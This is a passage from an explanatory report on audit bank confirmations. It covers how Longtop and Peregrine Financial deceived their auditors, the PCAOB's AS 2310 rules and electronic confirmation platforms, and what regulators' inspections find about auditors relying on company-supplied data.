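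During its audit of Longtop for the year to March 31, 2011, Deloitte sent staff to visit some of the banks. It described the results in its resignation letter, reprinted in full in Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff*. Bank employees said they had no record of certain transactions and that the earlier confirmation replies were false. The deposits they reported differed significantly from those in the replies and in Longtop's books. They also reported large loans that appeared in neither. The missing loans matter because a company that borrows money, deposits it and hides the debt has real cash but is no richer.

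Deloitte's only explanation for going back was that it had judged follow-up visits appropriate. It had recently resigned as auditor of another Chinese company, China MediaExpress, partly over bank confirmations, which may have made it more careful. Norris inferred that Deloitte had apparently approached the banks' headquarters rather than the local branches that had vouched for the cash before, but Deloitte's letter mentions only visits and "bank staff".

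On May 17 Deloitte began a formal second round of written confirmations. Longtop officials, including the chief operating officer, stopped it within hours. The company called banks and claimed that Deloitte was not its auditor. Its staff seized confirmation papers on bank premises, threatened to keep the auditors from leaving Longtop's offices unless they left the audit files behind, and took some of their working papers.

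Longtop's phone calls to its banks show how much control a company keeps even when the auditor chooses how to contact the bank. Because banks want their customer's consent before they answer, the customer can block a confirmation by denying that the person asking is its auditor. Longtop's calls came too late, because bank employees had already talked to the visiting Deloitte staff. The calls were also evidence that the cash was missing, since a company that had it would have wanted the banks to answer.

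On May 20 Longtop's chairman, Jia Xiao Gong, told a Deloitte partner by telephone that there had been "fake revenue in the past" and therefore fake cash on the books. He blamed "senior management" but would not say how much was false or for how long. Deloitte resigned two days later.

### Did bankers help Longtop?

Norris wrote that the case was apparently "a tale of corrupt bankers". Deloitte did not accuse any bank employee in its letter, and its findings fit at least two explanations. Someone at a bank branch may have signed false replies, or someone at Longtop may have intercepted the requests and forged the answers, as Peregrine's founder did. Either way, bank employees would have disowned the earlier replies.

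The first attempts to investigate made little progress. Longtop's audit committee authorised hiring forensic accountants, according to Finextra's *Auditors exit and CFO quits as SEC probes Longtop*, but Longtop (2011) announced that all three committee members had resigned with effect from July 1. The SEC subpoenaed Deloitte's audit papers, which might have shown how the false replies arrived. Deloitte refused to provide them, and the SEC and the firm later jointly asked the court to dismiss the case. The New York Stock Exchange delisted the shares on August 29, 2011, according to White & Case's *Federal Court Sides with SEC*. The chairman's admission is strong evidence that cash was invented, but the bankers' involvement remained a suspicion.

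### Peregrine: the bank's post office box

A futures broker takes customers' money as security for their trades in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. American law requires the broker to keep this money in segregated accounts, apart from its own. Peregrine reported its balances every day to the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, which also audited the firm. Russell Wasendorf Sr., Peregrine's founder and chief executive, stole from a segregated account at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa.

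In a signed confession, copied on the trading forum NexusFi, Wasendorf wrote that he had the bank's statements delivered to him unopened and was the only person with online access to the account. He made a counterfeit within hours of receiving each real statement and gave it to his accounting department. When auditors began mailing confirmation forms to banks, he rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and listed it as the bank's address on the counterfeit statements. He collected the forms from the box, typed in the amount he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed them back. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa gives much the same account in the uncontested facts of *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*.

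NFA therefore mailed its own requests, but they went to the audited party, as the requests from Equity Funding's auditors had when they were sent to the false bank office in Chicago. NFA's president told a Senate committee that the address came from a letter in which the bank had supposedly acknowledged that the account held customers' money (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, Roth, 2012). He added that banks often use post office boxes for confirmation requests, which explains why the box did not look odd but not why NFA relied on the letter for the address.

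Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, gave the company even more control. The CFTC (2013), the federal futures regulator, found that Peregrine's accounting staff had prepared her confirmation request, identified the recipient and supplied the envelope. She then posted it to Wasendorf's PO box. The regulator permanently barred her from practising before it. Wasendorf had written the confirmations that both NFA and the auditor received, though each could have been reassured by the other's.

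He also restricted what the real bank could disclose. In January 2008 he instructed U.S. Bank not to allow any balance confirmations on the account. Later he asked it to direct all inquiries to two named employees and repeatedly asked it to tell him if anyone had questions. Even a request sent to the correct address might have gone unanswered, though a refusal would have given NFA a reason to investigate.

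### The true reply of May 2011

NFA received the correct balance fourteen months before the collapse. Peregrine's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked Hope Timmerman, one of the two bank employees, to confirm the balance. On May 13, 2011, Timmerman emailed NFA a form that gave it as $7,181,336.36, when Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million.

Wasendorf found out, told Timmerman there had been a mistake and got a copy of her form. On the next business day he sent NFA a "corrected" version with her forged signature and a balance of $218,650,550.96. According to the district court, NFA accepted this "without question". An earlier *PFGBest Update* from the trade blog RCM Alternatives quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the correction came by fax and that investigators traced the number to Wasendorf.

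Calling Timmerman at a number obtained from the bank would probably have ended the fraud that week. NFA later hired Berkeley Research Group to review its audits of Peregrine. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013) quotes the reviewers' finding that the field supervisor had not even compared Timmerman's figure with Peregrine's documents. The junior auditor who handled the papers accepted the correction and assumed the supervisor would deal with it. Eighteen of the 23 NFA employees who had audited Peregrine since 1995 had come straight from college.

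The Satyam and Wirecard auditors also received true replies and disregarded them, but they at least had a theory that reconciled the figures. NFA's staff had two forms for the same account, one showing thirty times the balance of the other, and did not ask the bank which was right.

Wasendorf's son sued U.S. Bank, claiming that an employee had helped to mislead the auditors. The bank denied any misconduct, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. The uncontested facts in the later court case are evidence against the son's claim, since Timmerman sent the true figure and Wasendorf forged her signature on the false one. In 2015 U.S. Bank agreed to a court order to pay $18 million to Peregrine's customers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders U.S. Bank National Association to Pay $18 Million* (2015). The CFTC had sued over how the bank held and used the customers' money, not over the confirmations.

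### The switch to electronic confirmation

NFA began its next audit in mid-June 2012 and told Peregrine that it would now confirm balances through an electronic platform, which would send requests to the bank without using the post office box. Peregrine had to authorise this. Wasendorf did so on July 8 and attempted suicide the next day, leaving his confession. NFA then had Peregrine employees go to the bank and put the manager on a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million and that the written confirmations for 2010 and 2011 had also been inflated.

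In *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud*, Fox (2012), who founded the platform, wrote that Wasendorf had resisted for months and that the bank's answers began to arrive through the platform within 24 hours of his consent. In Roth's account, by contrast, Wasendorf had received the authorisation form only a week before he signed it. Neither is a neutral witness, since Fox had a service to sell and Roth had an organisation to defend. Both accounts fit the simplest explanation, that Wasendorf gave up because he expected a reply he could not intercept.

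The false and true balances below come from Fox, the NFA's emergency order (reproduced in Finance Magnates' *NFA publishes MRA action against PFG*), and the CFTC's civil complaint (reported in Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*).

| Date | Balance claimed | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | about $207 million | under $10 million |
| March 2011 | about $218 million | under $10 million |
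| December 31, 2011 | about $220 million | about $6 million |
| July 2012 | over $220 million | about $5.1 million |

In its criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) initially charged Wasendorf only with making false statements to the CFTC from 2010 to July 2012, although he had confessed to nearly twenty years of forgery. In September he pleaded guilty to embezzling $215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers over twenty years. The court sentenced him to fifty years in prison, on January 31, 2013 according to the court and on January 23 according to the CFTC.

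Roth told the Senate that NFA's actions had uncovered the fraud, but did not mention Timmerman's reply. NFA deserves some credit for insisting on the authorisation. But an NFA director told the Berkeley reviewers that Bank of America had notified auditors after 2008 that it would no longer accept paper confirmations. RCM Alternatives concluded that outsiders had forced the change on NFA.

Accounts of earlier warnings also conflict. NFA's leaders said the review had found no customer complaints and no whistleblowers. Fox lists a client's 2004 letter about misuse of customers' money and an anonymous 2009 tip asking NFA to check Peregrine's bank information, but gives no source for either. The CFTC had at least one warning of its own, from a 1999 audit that found material violations and answers that seemed intended to mislead the examiners. It did not audit Peregrine again until 2007, and that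 was only a limited review.

### What changed between the two requests

At Longtop, Deloitte's staff went to the banks in person, so they did not depend on the post or on whoever had answered the earlier letters. If Norris was right, they also went to the banks' headquarters instead of the branches. Staff there can read the same ledger as branch employees but are less likely to be friends of a local customer. Asking headquarters protects against a corrupt branch employee who signs false letters, but not against one who can change the ledger.

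At Peregrine, it hardly mattered which level of the bank received the request. Timmerman worked in Cedar Falls and gave the true figure as soon as a request reached her. The important change was that the platform did not take the bank's address from Wasendorf's forged documents. Switching from paper to electronic messages would not have been enough by itself. Wasendorf also forged printouts of online bank balances, and he could have answered an email as easily as a letter if NFA had used an address he supplied.

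Both routes still required the company's consent. Longtop withdrew its cooperation within hours, and Wasendorf could have delayed longer. Repeating a request by an independent route therefore works best if the auditor treats obstruction as a finding instead of returning to the company's own documents.

A reply stating only the true balance would not have shown whether the money was pledged as security for a loan. Peregrine had guaranteed loans that U.S. Bank made to Wasendorf and one of his companies, and the district court held that a jury could find the customers' account was part of the security. Timmerman's form labelled the account "Customer Segregated Account", but she testified that she did not know what it was for. Douglas Boe, the senior banker on the relationship, said he had "no idea" what such an account was. They could report the balance reliably, but their reply was poor evidence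 that the bank was protecting the money for customers.

Confirming accounts on different dates leaves another gap. Between June 2008 and July 2012, Peregrine moved $94 million into the U.S. Bank account from a segregated account at JPMorgan Chase and sent $108.5 million back. An auditor who confirmed the two accounts on different dates could have counted some of the same money twice, even if both banks replied honestly. In August 2012 Roth described a proposed rule that would require brokers to give their self-regulator view-only online access to customer accounts. NFA could then check a balance on any day without asking the broker or the bank, and compare it with the broker's daily report.

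## The confirmation rules since 2025 and electronic confirmation platforms

When Peregrine collapsed in 2012, American auditors were using a confirmation standard that dated from 1992 and did not mention electronic platforms. The PCAOB had proposed a replacement in 2010 but never adopted it. In September 2023 the board adopted the present standard, AS 2310, and published a release in which it explained its choices and answered public comments (PCAOB, 2023). According to the PCAOB's project page, the standard applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, so auditors of calendar-year companies first used it for the 2025 accounts.

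Most of the duties in AS 2310 begin with "the auditor should". In PCAOB standards, this means auditors must take the step unless they can show that what they did instead was good enough. "Should consider" only requires them to think about the step.

### Which balances auditors must confirm

Under AS 2310, auditors should ask third parties to confirm the cash they hold for the company, or look directly at the third parties' records. Cash here includes short-term investments that the company can quickly turn into a known sum, and money held by businesses other than banks, such as money transfer firms.

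The duty applies only if the auditor sees a risk of material misstatement in the cash balance, and it does not cover every account. The PCAOB suggests choosing accounts with large balances or high activity, or accounts the company opened or closed during the year. At Parmalat and Satyam, confirming a few accounts would have covered nearly all the reported cash.

Auditors should also confirm receivables, including a bank's loans to its customers, but the standard allows an exception that it does not allow for cash. In some industries, such as healthcare and utilities, few customers reply, and large retailers often refuse as a matter of policy. An auditor whose experience suggests that nobody will answer can instead use outside evidence that the company has on file, such as customers' later payments or a carrier's shipping documents. A computer match between the company's own sales, receivables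 and cash entries is not enough by itself, since Satyam's invented invoices and receipts would have passed such a test.

The auditor must tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, if cash or receivables pose a significant risk and the auditor has neither confirmed them with the outside party nor looked at that party's records.

### From the address to the reply

The auditor must select the items, send the requests and receive the replies, and cannot hand any of these tasks to the company's internal auditors. Many internal auditors objected that this rule called their competence and independence into question. The PCAOB replied that it had not meant to do so, but kept the rule. Keeping the rule seems right because internal auditors work for the audited party, and the outside auditor is spared from judging whether they would resist pressure from their managers.

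The standard requires auditors to make sure that a confirmation request has the right address. Some do this by comparing the address the company gave them with the postal addresses or email domains on the respondent's website. The PCAOB mentions this example in its release but left it out of the standard so that auditors would not think it was the only check they need. One commenter opposed any specific requirement to check addresses, arguing that it would not deter people who are determined to deceive auditors. But the managers of Equity Funding and the founder of Peregrine were such people, and their false addresses worked only because nobody checked them.

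Auditors should consider what they know about a respondent's motives and who told them. For example, managers who say that a supplier is unlikely to answer may be trying to hide how much the company owes that supplier.

A confirmation must be in writing. A telephone call does not count, even if recorded on video, although the auditor may use it as other evidence. By this definition, the bank employees who spoke to Deloitte's staff about Longtop did not give a confirmation, and neither did the bank manager who spoke to the NFA about Peregrine. A written reply is a better record that a balance is correct, but an auditor has good reason to act if a bank says, even by telephone, that a balance is false.

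Some warning signs have innocent explanations. For example, a reply may come from an unexpected email address because the bank answers all auditors from one central account. The auditor must verify the explanation and find other evidence if doubt remains.

The reply may also disagree with the books. In the PCAOB's example, the company's records show that a customer owes $20,000 on an invoice, but the customer says $18,000. The customer had overpaid another invoice by $2,000 and applied the excess to this one, while the company recorded it differently. Nothing is wrong with the accounts, but the auditor should generally check this against outside evidence, such as the customer's payments, and not just accept the company's explanation.

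### When nobody answers

If no reply comes, the auditor must follow up with the respondent. The PCAOB first proposed requiring a second formal request, but several firms called this too prescriptive, and the final rule allows an automated reminder. If there is still no answer, the auditor uses alternative procedures, such as checking for later payments on a receivable, and reconsiders the risk of fraud. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence may be unable to give a clean opinion.

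The auditor can do no further work on a few unanswered requests if they could not change the result. Suppose the auditor writes to customers about 50 invoices and receives 45 satisfactory replies. Alternative procedures show that two of the other five invoices are correct. The auditor then assumes that the last three are entirely false and that the same proportion of all the company's invoices is false too. If this would not change the auditor's conclusion about the accounts, the three need no further work.

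A negative confirmation request asks for an answer only if the respondent disagrees. When Satyam's auditors sent such requests and heard nothing, the customers might have agreed with the figures or never read the letters. The PCAOB thinks silence has become even harder to interpret, because people now receive far more email and many banks tell customers to ignore unexpected messages about their accounts. A dishonest company can also easily defeat negative requests by throwing them away. The auditor would notice a missing reply to an ordinary request, but can't tell a discarded negative request from one the customer agreed with.

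The old standard let auditors rely on negative confirmation requests alone under certain low-risk conditions. Under AS 2310, auditors can use them only to supplement other tests. They may still be useful for many small, similar balances, such as deposits at a bank, if the auditor has tested the bank's controls and expects few disagreements.

### Direct access and the client's login

Instead of sending a confirmation request, an auditor can look at the bank's records. The PCAOB's first draft did not offer this option for cash. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents American auditors of public companies, wrote in its comment letter that some auditors already had view-only access to their clients' bank information. The PCAOB agreed that such evidence would be "at least as persuasive" as a confirmation and added the option to the final rule.

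In the PCAOB's example, the bank itself gives the auditor a read-only login. The auditor sees the bank's own records without anyone writing or delivering a reply. This satisfies the PCAOB's requirement for cash, although the PCAOB does not call it a confirmation.

The PCAOB mentions using a login supplied by the client only as an alternative procedure for when a confirmation has failed. The auditor may then use the client's login, or watch one of the client's employees sign in, after checking that the bank's website is genuine. CalCPA (2026), a Californian accountants' society, warns that the auditor cannot be sure that the website is real, that nobody has manipulated the data, or that the login shows all of the client's accounts.

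A login supplied by the client can still give the auditor useful evidence. If the auditor enters the bank's web address independently and reaches the real site, the balance shown comes from the bank's ledger. Peregrine's founder could forge printouts of online balances, but he would have had much more difficulty changing what the NFA saw on U.S. Bank's own website. The login's main weakness is that the client can choose which accounts it opens.

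A dishonest company can also exploit the order of these steps. If it prevents the bank from answering, for instance by withholding consent, the auditor moves on to alternative procedures, in which the company may supply the login. When a confirmation fails, auditors therefore need to ask why the bank did not reply and take seriously their duty to reconsider the fraud risk.

### Bank statements and other files that the company passes on

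Auditors will often still depend on outside documents that the company has received and stored, particularly for receivables that customers will not confirm. The PCAOB proposed amendments on such evidence in June 2023. Under the amended evidence standard, AS 1105, auditors must test either whether the company changed these documents, when they are electronic, or its controls over them. For companies that report by calendar year, the new rule first applies to audits of the 2026 accounts.

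These two options offer very different protection against fraud by managers. An auditor who compares a PDF bank statement with the one on the bank's website will notice a false balance. Testing controls offers less protection, because controls may stop a clerk from editing the file, but senior managers can often override them. Satyam's false monthly statements came from the chairman's office, so an auditor who tested the accounts department's controls might have found that its staff handled the statements properly. For a large cash balance, checking with the bank makes more sense.

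### How a confirmation platform works

Many American banks now answer auditors' confirmation requests only through an electronic platform. CalCPA lists Confirmation.com, Circit and CCH Axcess Validate among the main platforms, and reports that replies through them usually take one to three days, compared with two or three weeks by post.

A bank enrols on the platform before any particular audit. The platform's operator needs to verify the bank's identity and establish which of its employees or departments may answer requests. This step is the most valuable for an auditor, because the bank's address no longer has to come from the company under audit.

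The auditor later creates a request that names the bank, the account and the date. The client must authorise the bank to disclose the balance, as Peregrine's founder eventually did. The platform then sends the request to the enrolled bank, where an employee or an automated system looks up the balance and replies to the auditor through the platform. The client never handles the request or the reply, but it still decides whether to consent and usually tells the auditor which accounts exist.

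Platforms protect this exchange with encryption, digital signatures and logins that require more than a password. CalCPA warns that a company or its accomplice could build a copy of a bank's confirmation website, and that this risk is greater for platforms that rely on links in notification emails. An auditor who follows such a link without checking it lets someone else choose the address, much as the NFA did when it mailed its forms to Peregrine's post office box.

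### When auditors may rely on an intermediary

Appendix B of AS 2310 requires an auditor who uses an intermediary, such as a platform, to understand how it prevents anyone from intercepting or altering requests and replies, and to determine whether these controls work. The auditor must also assess whether the audited company could override these controls, for example because it owns part of the intermediary, finances it or has contractual rights over it.

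Auditors seldom need to test a platform's computers themselves. Some platforms provide a SOC report, in which an independent auditor assesses the design and operation of the platform's controls. An audit firm's head office can evaluate the report once for all the firm's audits, but each audit team still has to consider whether it is recent enough. For example, if the report covers the year to September and the team sends its requests in January, the team needs to find out whether the controls have changed since September. The team also needs to check whether the platform verifies banks' addresses and, if it does not, verify them another way.

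The auditor must not use the platform if the controls do not work and the auditor cannot compensate for the weakness, or if the company could override the controls. In either case, the auditor should write to the bank directly or, if that is impossible, use alternative procedures.

The PCAOB's draft was stricter and would have ruled out a platform at the first indication of a problem. The Center for Audit Quality objected that many banks reply only through a platform and that a few platforms now dominate the market. One bad SOC report could therefore have disrupted confirmations across the profession. Under the final rule, an auditor who learns that one access control has failed can test other controls or examine the platform's logs for signs of unauthorized access. This change is sensible, but the profession still depends on a few companies.

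A perfect result on this test shows only that the message arrived as the respondent sent it. If the trustee that confirmed Wirecard's money had used a secure platform, the platform would still have delivered the false balances unchanged.

### The international standard and private companies

The IAASB's standard on confirmations, ISA 505, dates from 2008. It sets out how to carry out a confirmation but, unlike AS 2310, does not require auditors to confirm cash or receivables. Guidance attached to ISA 505 covers intermediaries that coordinate replies, whereas the PCAOB put its rules on them in AS 2310 itself. National versions of ISA 505 can be stricter. According to CalCPA, the British version now prohibits negative requests.

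One advantage of ISA 505 over the American standard is that it covers what to do if managers refuse to let the auditor send a request. The PCAOB considered adding such a rule but decided that its other standards already covered the problem. Those standards require auditors to report unreasonable restrictions to the audit committee and to consider whether managers are withholding evidence of fraud. This may be enough in law, but an auditor having trouble with a confirmation would find the instructions more easily if they were in the confirmation standard.

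Audits of American private companies and charities follow the standards of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. In February 2025 the AICPA proposed bringing its confirmation rules closer to the PCAOB's. In April 2026 CalCPA still described this as a proposal that would apply, at the earliest, to periods ending on or after December 15, 2027.

The AICPA's proposal would normally require auditors to confirm significant cash balances. Unlike the PCAOB's rules, it would let them skip this step if they documented why a confirmation would be ineffective. It would also require them to assess the reliability of any confirmation platform they used.

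The AICPA accepts direct access as a form of confirmation if the bank provides the access codes, while the PCAOB treats it as a separate procedure. This makes little practical difference because both accept the evidence. A login from the client would not count as direct access under the AICPA's proposal either, but the auditor could use the information it gave access to as other evidence.

### What a proper confirmation can miss

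These rules cannot make a respondent tell the truth. PCAOB staff advise auditors to ask whether the company has influence over the respondent. For example, a supplier that depends on one customer for most of its business may sign whatever that customer wants. The Center for Audit Quality warned the PCAOB against creating an "unrealistic expectation" that confirmations would uncover most frauds, because collusion makes fraud much harder to detect.

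Direct access offers some protection against a corrupt bank employee who cannot change the ledger. It helps less if a trustee supposedly holds the money, as at Wirecard. AS 2310 directs auditors to take into account the substance of the company's arrangements, but it does not specifically require them to seek evidence from the trustee's bank.

CalCPA also notes that a bank's automated reply about one account does not show whether the company has others. The PCAOB's draft included a reminder for auditors to test whether the company's lists were accurate and complete. The board dropped it after firms pointed out that AS 1105 already requires this. But an account missing from a list is hard to find by checking that list, so the auditor has to look elsewhere, for instance for transfers to unknown accounts in the bank statements.

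Pledged cash is easier to deal with, because the auditor can ask the bank about loans and guarantees in the same letter. Longtop's hidden loans show why auditors need this information. But under AS 2310 auditors only have to consider asking, depending on how risky they think these arrangements are. One commenter wanted to make the question compulsory in most cases. The Center for Audit Quality wanted the weaker "may consider", and complained that auditors would have to document why they had not asked about a credit line they had already judged harmless. The extra question seems worth the small effort, since the auditor is writing to the bank anyway and could learn that the company cannot freely use its money. It would still miss some pledges, because the bank may not know about a pledge to another lender.

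### Objections and costs

The PCAOB received 46 comment letters on its 2022 draft. Commenters disagreed mainly over how much to leave to auditors' judgment. The Center for Audit Quality argued that a fixed duty to confirm cash would encourage a "checklist" mentality and waste time where the risk was low or the bank was unlikely to answer. Investor groups thought the draft gave auditors too much freedom over receivables and wanted exceptions only where other evidence would be more persuasive than a confirmation.

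The PCAOB compromised by keeping the duty to confirm cash but allowing direct access as a substitute. For receivables, the draft had required any substitute to be as persuasive as a confirmation, and firms said they would struggle to prove this. Under the final rule, the test is instead whether it is feasible to get evidence directly from the customer. The auditors' argument is fairly strong for receivables, where thousands of customers may ignore their letters, but weaker for large cash balances, which are usually held at a few banks that are used to answering auditors.

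The board expected "relatively modest" costs, partly because some large firms already confirmed cash as a matter of policy. It had little data and did not estimate the total cost in dollars. Smaller firms will probably have to change more, and they cannot easily afford the central confirmation offices that some large firms run. Companies may pay part of the cost through higher audit fees. The board also acknowledged that the benefits will be smaller at firms that already follow similar procedures.

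One commenter doubted that a new standard would improve audits much, because inspectors had mostly criticised auditors for failing to follow the old one. The PCAOB answered that it was also responding to frauds that auditors had missed and to changes in technology, and that clearer rules would help. This is a fair defence of the rules on platforms and cash, which filled gaps, but it does not fully answer the objection. Price Waterhouse's manual already prohibited clients from sending confirmation requests, but its staff let Satyam send them.

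## What inspectors find about reliance on company-supplied information

American regulators acted against Price Waterhouse's Indian firms only after Satyam had collapsed, but regulators also inspect audits in which no fraud has come to light. Each year they choose some of a firm's recent audits, read parts of the files and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence. In recent inspections, American regulators rarely criticised confirmations and much more often found that an auditor had used the company's own data without testing it.

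### How many audits fall short

The PCAOB's most serious kind of finding is that an auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. In its 2025 inspections, which mostly covered audits of 2024 accounts, it found this in 39 of the 312 audits it reviewed at the six largest American firms, or 12.5%. The rates below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

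| Firm | Audits reviewed in 2025 | Deficient in 2025 | 2025 rate | 2024 rate | 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| EY | 64 | 3 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 9 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| BDO | 29 | 10 | 34% | 60% | 86% |

The first four firms are the Big Four, whose audit clients make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Their combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY credited its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

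It is unclear how much of the fall reflects better audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of about 17%. It also notes that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but has not explained this much larger one. But the rate has been low before. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and had more than doubled by 2022.

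Results are worse outside the Big Four. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they reviewed in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), grades each audit it inspects. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, 79% of 116 audits were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. At the six largest firms, 83% of audits met this standard, compared with 46% at the others. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten the year before.

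The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members about their inspections of six global audit networks. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers 836 inspected audits of listed companies, 292 of which (35%) had at least one significant deficiency. The share fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 but has risen every year since, although the networks had agreed to aim for 24% by 2027. The survey generally covers inspection reports issued in the year to June 2025, so it does not reflect the latest American results.

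The PCAOB's 12.5% includes only audits with unsupported opinions, whereas IFIAR's members report any significant failure to meet auditing standards. These percentages therefore do not show that American audits are better than those elsewhere.

### How often untested company data is the problem

The PCAOB's report on each audit firm lists the most common deficiencies, one of which is insufficient testing of the data or reports that auditors used to check figures in the accounts. This was the most common deficiency in *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026), affecting five of the nine deficient audits. It affected five of ten in *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026), where it tied for most common with poorly tested estimates, and one of three in *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). Across the three firms, it affected half of the deficient audits and about 9% of all audits inspected.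 Nearly all the untested information had come from the company under audit.

At Grant Thornton, the number of audits with this problem rose from two to five in a year, even though the total number of deficient audits fell. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports a related problem in three of eight deficient audits, where the auditors had not properly tested the controls over data that the audited company used in its own internal checks.

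IFIAR's members reported 43 findings about untested data or reports produced by management (44 a year earlier). These findings made up about 5% of all findings in the survey, but the true share is probably higher because some regulators did not break down their findings in this much detail.

Auditors also accept too much of what managers tell them. The largest group in IFIAR's breakdown, with 95 findings, concerns auditors who did not properly assess whether the assumptions behind an estimate were reasonable. The FRC ranks its findings by area of the accounts rather than by type of evidence, and impairment is at the top of its list. Impairment is the reduction in an asset's recorded value when it is no longer worth that much. To decide whether a factory has lost value, for example, managers forecast what it will earn, and the auditor has to judge the forecast. The FRC had findings in 49%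 of the inspections that covered impairment, most commonly because auditors had not sufficiently evaluated or challenged managers' assumptions.

In at least four American audits, three by Grant Thornton and one by BDO, the auditors checked some item only by asking about it. In one, Grant Thornton's staff tested the amount a company had set aside for excess and obsolete inventory only by questioning its managers, which is not sufficient under auditing standards.

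Over three years of inspections covering 539 audits at BDO, Deloitte, Grant Thornton and KPMG, the PCAOB cited its confirmation standard only five times, compared with 92 times for its general standard on audit evidence. The low count is weak evidence that auditors handled bank confirmations well, because the standard in force at the time did not require them to confirm cash, and cash was not among the five areas that inspectors reviewed most often at any of these firms.

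### A sound sample from a false list

One of Grant Thornton's clients, an information technology company that the PCAOB calls Issuer H, earned some of its revenue based on the hours its staff worked. The auditors tested this revenue using hours from the company's time-recording system. The PCAOB found that they had tested neither the accuracy and completeness of the hours nor the company's controls over them.

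BDO did the same with payroll information from a healthcare company. Deloitte tested a company's revenue using the company's own report on customer discounts. It did not test the report, even though it had identified revenue as a fraud risk.

Suppose a company's time system contains 1,000 entries of ten hours each, billed at $150 an hour. The company reports $1.5 million of revenue, but someone has made up 200 of the entries, so the true figure is $1.2 million. An auditor draws a random sample of 50 entries, which will probably include about ten false ones. For each entry, the auditor multiplies the hours by the hourly rate and compares the result with the recorded revenue. All 50 agree, because the company calculated its revenue from the same entries. The sample was large enough to include false entries, but the test could not expose them. To expose them, the auditor would have needed evidence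 from outside the system, such as the hours that customers had approved. Satyam's auditors also had false invoices in their samples and passed them.

A list can also be false because it is incomplete. Suppose a company owes $10 million to 1,000 suppliers but gives the auditor a list of only 800 debts, totalling $8 million. The auditor picks 60 at random and writes directly to the suppliers, who all confirm the amounts. The auditor can now be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the debts on the list are wrong. But the auditor could not have picked any of the 200 missing debts, and even writing to all 800 suppliers would not have revealed them. The auditor would do better to start with the bank's record of payments after the end of the year and check whether the debts being paid off were on the list.

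Auditors can instead test the controls over the system that produced a report, but this works only if the controls are effective. In one Grant Thornton audit and one BDO audit, the auditors used data from the company's computer systems without enough further testing, even though the company had reported that its controls over those systems were ineffective. Auditors also test fewer items when they think a company's controls work, so misplaced trust in controls can make samples too small. The PCAOB criticised Grant Thornton for relying too heavily on controls in three audits and Deloitte in one.

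### Why auditors accept the company's data

The FRC has collected the causes that British audit firms most often identify when they investigate their own failures. Audit teams reuse the previous year's approach and assume they already know the company. They pay too little attention to areas that seem routine, and they tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Companies provide information late or in poor condition, and teams do not adjust. Senior reviewers get involved too late to challenge the work. Some firms have hired behavioural psychologists to help, and others are analysing what causes tight deadlines.

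These explanations are plausible, especially habit, which fits Satyam, where the auditors accepted bank letters from the company quarter after quarter. But the firms started from failed audits and looked for causes. Without comparing them with audits that went well under the same deadlines, the firms cannot show that deadlines caused the failures. The explanations also cover audit failures in general, not only failures to test company data.

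The FRC's summary of common causes does not mention fees. An audit firm has little reason to tell its regulator that it feared losing a client, but Deloitte's Italian firm reportedly feared losing Parmalat.

Familiarity with a client cannot be the whole explanation either. Six of the 19 deficient audits at BDO and Grant Thornton were the firm's first audit of that company, including the one in which BDO did not test the payroll information. In these audits, the firm had no long relationship with the client and no earlier work of its own to reuse. The six cases don't show that new auditors do worse, since inspectors may choose more first-year audits because they consider them risky. But replacing the auditor will not solve the problem if the new one also trusts the company's reports.

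A printed report may also seem more objective than a manager's explanation. An auditor who would question a manager's estimate of hours worked may accept the same number from a computer system, even though employees typed it in.

### What inspections can miss

The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection because it considers them risky, so its results do not represent all audits. At BDO, Deloitte, Grant Thornton and KPMG, 28 of the 138 audits it chose for risk (20%) were deficient, compared with two of the other 46 (4%). These numbers are small, but they suggest that the published rates overstate how common serious deficiencies are. However, when the FRC added some lower-risk audits to its inspections of the six largest British firms, it found no significant difference in quality.

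A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts are wrong. Inspectors found 30 deficient audits at the same four American firms, but only one company restated its accounts in connection with these inspections. That company, a BDO client, had miscalculated a loss on businesses it planned to sell, an error unrelated to untested data.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, also argues in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection reports do not comprehensively assess a firm, and that the falling rates show firms making meaningful progress on earlier findings. BDO and Grant Thornton responded that they had considered the PCAOB's findings and taken the steps its standards required.

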